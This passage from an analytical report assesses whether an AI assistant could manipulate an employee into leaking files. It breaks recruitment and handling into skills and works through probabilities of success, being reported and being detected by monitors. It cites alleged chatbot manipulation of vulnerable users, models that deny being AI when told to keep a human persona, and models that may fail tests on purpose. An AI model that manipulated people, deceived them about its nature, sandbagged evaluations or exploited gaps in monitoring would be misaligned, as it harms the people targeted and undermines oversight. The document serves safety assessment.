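If the allegations are true, they would be important evidence about ability even if mirroring explains them. They would show that a chatbot can keep a vulnerable person's trust while turning him against his family, and that he will take serious physical risks because of what it tells him. A developer could no longer say that nobody would take such risks for a machine. But the allegations would not show that the chatbot could get a chosen person to do a chosen thing. That would require evidence that the chatbot had a goal, which would come close to demonstrating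 handling itself.

An assessor would therefore be wrong to treat this case as a demonstration of handling, but also wrong to dismiss it because Gemini had no plan. A criminal could supply the plan, and an argument that an AI is unable to sustain manipulation has to hold in that situation too. Nobody knows whether Gemini would have the same influence if it were working toward a goal. It might not, because mirroring works by going along with the user, whereas a handler must sometimes contradict a source who is too eager or too frightened.

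Ingram also likens the alleged conversations to *Zersetzung*, the East German secret police's practice of destroying a dissident's relationships and confidence until he doubted his own sense of reality. As Ingram says, this breaks a person down, whereas recruitment builds an asset. He thinks the complaint describes both at once, but it is hard to see how both could succeed. A source has to stay calm, keep a job and seem normal to colleagues, and a man who has cut himself off from his family and believes federal agents are after him can't do that for long.

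Secrecy and isolation are therefore different skills, although both keep other people from interfering. Isolation removes the people who might talk the recruit out of cooperating. A handler whose recruit works in an office would more often need secrecy without isolation, because colleagues would notice if the recruit suddenly withdrew. The evidence that a chatbot can bring about either is mostly allegations, such as those in the Gavalas suit. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes another unproven claim, filed in November, that Gemini coached a 13-year-old to hide her distress from her family.

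### Whether the handler has to be human

Burkett calls the case officer's presence "the ultimate social proof" because the officer, and the organisation behind the officer, constantly remind a source that they are doing the right thing. He wants the source to see the officer as one of the few people who understand them, and to look forward to each meeting with someone they could trust with their life. On this view, a frightened source needs someone physically present, and good advice by text would not replace that.

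The fake consultancies and the sabotage recruiters on Telegram are evidence against this, because both got work out of people they hired and directed entirely online. However, the sabotage recruiters could often lose a recruit without much harm to their plans, and the consultancies' recruits may not have known that they were spying. Neither group of recruits needed the kind of reassurance that Burkett has in mind. As far as anyone knows, humans also wrote the messages. These cases show that some handling works without physical presence, but not that a machine could do it.

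Still, they weaken the argument from presence considerably. A source who knows the handler only through text can't easily tell whether the handler is human, so success depends on how well the messages are written and timed. An AI office assistant can't pass as human, but an employee may assume that a request from the company's own system has the company's approval, and would then need no courage to comply. That assumption would be less convincing once the assistant asked the employee to keep something from the company.

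Handovers may be easier to avoid with a model than with a human officer, because a model doesn't get posted to another country. But developers retire models and companies change suppliers, and the replacement may have no record of the relationship.

### How much evidence there is for each part

| Part of handling | Closest evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | AI agents gave shop and café staff work to do, with frequent mistakes | Seen in real use, for open work |
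| Debriefing | AI agents interviewed job applicants by phone | Shown only in part or by proxy |
| Secrecy and isolation | Unproven claims in lawsuits | No direct evidence |
| Answering fear and doubt | People in trials felt understood by chatbots, but had little to fear | Shown only in part or by proxy |
| Sustaining motivation | Staff worked for an AI manager, on pay that a company guaranteed | Shown only in part or by proxy |
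| Checking honesty | An AI manager acted on lateness, which is easy to observe | No direct evidence |
| Ending or handing over | An AI manager decided on one open dismissal; no known handover | Shown only in part or by proxy |

Setting tasks is the only part of handling that models have been seen doing in real use, and most of that evidence comes from two small businesses run by one company. No published trial or confirmed case appears to show a model directing someone through secret, risky work for weeks. Handling as a whole is therefore rated "no direct evidence". That is weak evidence that a model couldn't do it, because few people seem to have looked.

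Researchers could run a harmless test by paying volunteers to do dull tasks for two months and to keep the details from a partner who is paid to find them out. An AI would direct some volunteers, a trained human would direct others, and the rest would follow a fixed schedule. Volunteers could earn more by reporting work they had not done, which would test whether the AI notices. To tell whether the AI was handling volunteers or only mirroring them, the researchers could give it a randomly chosen goal for each volunteer and see whether that person's actions followed the goal or their own inclinations.

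## Combining the ratings to judge an inability claim

Handling has the weakest evidence of the six skills, so a developer looking for a bottleneck would probably start there. Whether handling alone can support the claim about the employee depends on how the skills combine and how many people the model talks with.

| Skill | Rating | Closest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Seen in real use for finding and listing people; only in part for recruitment | Criminals used AI to build target lists for phishing | Picking out people who would agree |
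| Assessment | Shown only in part or by proxy | Models inferred personality from interviews and diaries | Motives, and reactions to a risky request |
| Rapport | Shown in controlled trials with people | People trusted a disguised AI over a week and grew attached to an acknowledged one over four | Three months, with a hidden goal |
| Incremental commitment | Shown only in part or by proxy | Models obtained signatures and donations | Whether small requests made a large one easier |
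| Stage judgement | Shown only in part or by proxy | A model that could switch strategies got the most signatures | Decisions made over days or weeks |
| Handling | No direct evidence | AI managers gave shop and café staff open work | Secret, risky work |

The lower ratings mostly reflect missing or indirect studies. No published test of any of the six skills has shown a current model trying hard with real people, over a realistic period, and failing. To argue inability, a developer has to identify a skill that models lack, but at present can only point to skills that few people have tested.

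### A worked example

The ratings describe evidence and don't convert into probabilities, but invented numbers can show how much depends on the wording of the claim. Suppose the assistant already talks every day with the employee who can open the files. Target selection is then unnecessary, which leaves five skills. Give the model a 50% chance of success with each, provided it has succeeded with the earlier ones. Its chance of getting the files is

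0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If the chance for one of the skills is only 1%, the total falls to

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06%

This is below the 0.1% that Dassanayake and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable success rate. But the model may talk with many people who can open the files. If P is the chance of success with one person, the chance of at least one success among N people is

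1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

With P at 0.06%, that comes to about 1% for 20 people and about 46% for 1,000. The same model's ratings could therefore support an inability claim for a small team of administrators but not for a large company where everyone can open the files.

The group figures assume that results for different people are independent, which may be badly wrong. The 1% could mean that the model gets through the difficult step with 1 person in 100, or that the assessor sees a 1% chance that the model has the skill at all, in which case it would get through that step with everyone. Both readings give 0.06% for a single employee, but for 1,000 employees the first gives 46% and the second only about 1%. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the same model may be in use at thousands of companies, and if it has the skill, all of them are exposed.

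### The risk of being reported

The example also leaves out discovery. Suppose that the model approaches people one at a time, that each approach has a 1% chance of being reported, and that the first report ends the campaign. If s is the chance that an approach succeeds and r is the chance that someone reports it, the chance that a success comes before the first report is

s / (s + r) = 0.000625 / (0.000625 + 0.01) ≈ 6%

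This holds however many people the model can try. For 1,000 people, reporting cuts the risk from 46% to 6%. For 20 people, reporting makes almost no difference, because the model would have an 82% chance of trying all of them without being reported.

Reporting can matter more than a weak skill because it limits the number of attempts. Without it, a model with any chance of success will eventually succeed if it can keep finding new people, and a weak skill only makes this take longer. But reporting gives much less protection against a model that is good at all five skills. With each skill at 50%, the model would succeed before the first report about 76% of the time.

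The 6% is probably too optimistic for an AI, which can approach everyone at once. Among 1,000 people, about 10 would report it during the three months, but an employee might copy the files before the first report arrived. The calculation also assumes that the employer believes the report and shuts the assistant down everywhere.

Someone also has to notice the manipulation. Gressel and colleagues tested whether software could detect romance-baiting, a scam in which a supposed friend or partner builds trust and then steers the victim into a fake investment. They had GPT-4.1 generate 250 week-long conversations covering the stages before any money is involved, and ran three moderation tools on them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax-scam conversations but only 2% of the romance-baiting ones. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations. All of the romance-baiting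 flags were false alarms about harmless messages.

These tools examined one message at a time, and OpenAI's looks mainly for toxic language, so the result doesn't show that all monitoring would fail. Gressel's group recommends software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of money. Still, an employer who relies on ordinary filters should assume that r depends almost entirely on the staff.

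The safety case can include employee reporting, but only as part of a control argument. A developer who says the model "could not" get the files because an employee would report it is relying on the employees' behavior rather than the model's inability, and needs evidence about the employees.

### What scam syndicates leave to people

Evaluators can check the ratings against organisations that already manipulate people for money over weeks or months. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel's team interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, many of which run from guarded compounds. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

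Insiders described a strict division of labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% ran the money stage, in which the victim invests, and handled management, laundering and technology. Once a victim trusted a low-level worker, the worker had to pass the victim on to someone senior.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed then said they used it in their daily work. They mostly used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody reported an AI running the whole trust-building stage by itself.

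This pattern fits the ratings quite well. Syndicates use AI in the stages that mainly require target selection, assessment and rapport. People still run the money stage, which depends more on incremental commitment, stage judgement and handling. A developer could cite this as evidence that models can't carry out that stage.

Cheap labour better explains why people still work in the trust-building stage. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to commercial models. Their continued use is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do. The cost advantage may not last either, since Gressel and colleagues note that prices are falling and that police raids make large compounds riskier to run.

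Syndicates left the money stage to a few senior staff because of caution, not cost. They kept their ordinary human workers out of it too, which doesn't show that ordinary people are incapable of it. One mistake at this stage can waste weeks of work, and replacing a few senior staff would save relatively little. Gressel's group expects humans to keep handling the final stage for these reasons, although it also mentions the need to read emotional cues and respond to resistance, which is closer to an argument about ability.

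The interviews therefore do little to support the developer's claim of inability. The evidence would be stronger if a syndicate had given the money stage to a model, lost victims and gone back to using people, but the paper describes no such case. If models became cheaper than coerced labour and syndicates still used people to build trust, cost would no longer explain that choice.

The interviews are also a limited check on the ratings. The staffing figures come from one division, and the interviews about AI ended in 2025, so they describe older models. Scammers also don't need any particular victim.

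### How an inability claim fails

An inability claim can fail because the weak skill is unnecessary. Suppose handling is the skill with the 1% chance, and the employee can copy all the files in one afternoon. The manipulator doesn't need to direct anyone for weeks, so handling can be left out of the calculation. With the other four skills at 50% each, the chance of success is about 6% per person. Among 20 people, the chance of at least one success rises from about 1% to 72%. The original claim is only about whether the employee hands the files over, so the skill with the least evidence is a poor basis for it.

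A human partner can have a similar effect. If a criminal takes over at the difficult step and succeeds half the time, the chance returns to 3% per person, or 47% for at least one success among 20. The scam compounds already pass victims to someone else when the work gets harder, so an assessor has good reason to expect criminals to do the same after a model has done the early work.

Testers can easily mistake refusal for inability because both leave them with no manipulation to measure. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade people on extreme topics. In August 2025, four leading models tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful subjects. Newer versions of GPT and Claude tried less often than earlier ones, while newer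 versions of Gemini tried more often. A version that tries less often may still be just as persuasive when it does try.

Trained reluctance can also disappear quickly. AI companies train their models to admit to being AI, but Gressel's group told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five different versions of the question of whether it was AI, 20 times each. None ever admitted it.

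Weak testing is a less obvious problem, because a test can look thorough and still be far too small. To be 99% confident that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, a tester who sees no successes needs about 4,600 independent attempts. That many attempts is feasible for conversations of a few minutes, but hardly for three-month relationships. If none of the 22 people who finished Gressel's week-long experiment had installed the app, a tester could only have concluded with the same 99% confidence that the success rate was below about 19%.

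Dassanayake and colleagues suggest getting the model's best effort by testing a version that its developer has not trained to refuse. They also want the tests to cover a wide range of settings and people, since a model that fails with sceptical engineers might succeed with lonely ones. Even then, a model that recognises a test may fail on purpose.

Finally, the model may have changed. Gemma 2's failure to raise extra money for charity in 2024 did not predict the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, which outdid professional canvassers within two years.

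### How developers treat manipulation

Most developers' thresholds are of limited help to an assessor because they concern harm on a much larger scale than the manipulation of one person. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google still calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. A model could be very good at getting one employee to leak files and still fall short of this level.

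Google also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches the level. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and a safety case before external release. Google doesn't require those safeguards for internal use, because its framework treats manipulation as a way for outsiders to misuse a model. Dassanayake's group is concerned about a model manipulating its own developer's staff. That danger comes under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to evade basic oversight but doesn't mention manipulation.

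Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applies its threshold. Its study of 610 participants, like the experiments by Akbulut's group, compared talking with the model to reading flashcards. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference between the two models' effects was not statistically significant, and neither model came near the alert thresholds. The report doesn't specify how large an effect would have reached them.

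Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few openly harmful replies. This is useful evidence about how the model behaves, but it doesn't measure whether the replies would have persuaded anyone.

The human study tested whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition, so the result has the same limits as other experiments with harmless requests. King (2026) writes in Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the company's controlled studies doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The company plans to study what models can do with voice, video and the ability to act on their own. It has also published the materials for its human studies, so an assessor could run the same test on another model.

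Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's latest model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that covers threat models, the capability level, elicitation and external testing. An assessment of Gemini 4 should start there, because the results for Gemini 3 Pro can't establish what Gemini 4 is unable to do.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of that process, to be handled through the company's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which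 of these tests persuasion failed.

Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. It also quoted an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought the terms of service could reasonably cover the risk, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That difficulty is a fair reason not to set a threshold, but it is also a reason to distrust inability claims, because a developer who can't measure an ability can't show that a model lacks it.

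OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its formal documents in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with election interference and influence operations as examples. It sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

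In safety-case terms, OpenAI is relying on control. This is reasonable for influence operations, which can leave traces across many accounts. It is less convincing for a friendly conversation between one employee and an office assistant, which ordinary filters would probably miss. Under the framework, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, a rule that would improve any inability argument.

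Like Google, Microsoft sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). An assessor should check what any developer's threshold measures before accepting "below our threshold" as an answer to the claim about the employee.

### What a defensible claim must state

A developer can make the claim much easier to judge by stating five things and the probability meant by "could not".

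- **Target group.** The claim should say whether it covers one named employee, the five administrators who can open the files, or everyone on the payroll. It should also say whether it includes people who are already willing to leak.
- **Duration.** If employees will use the assistant every day for three months, the evidence has to cover repeated contact with the same people. A large number of single conversations is not a substitute.
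- **Access.** This includes the model's memory, its tools and its opportunities to talk with people privately. The claim should also say whether a human partner may help, and whether the employee could hand over everything at once.
- **Model version.** The claim should name the exact version tested, including any extra training, and should lapse when the developer replaces the model or gives it new tools.
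- **Bottleneck skill.** The developer should name the skill that the model lacks, show that it failed when testers tried hard to draw the skill out, and explain why nothing in this deployment could replace it.

Poor handling might be enough to support an inability claim if an employee would have to pass on new files every week for a year. If one afternoon of copying is enough, the developer would need to show that the model fails at an earlier skill, most plausibly incremental commitment or stage judgement. The test would have to give the model weeks to prepare a person for a request that required a sacrifice.
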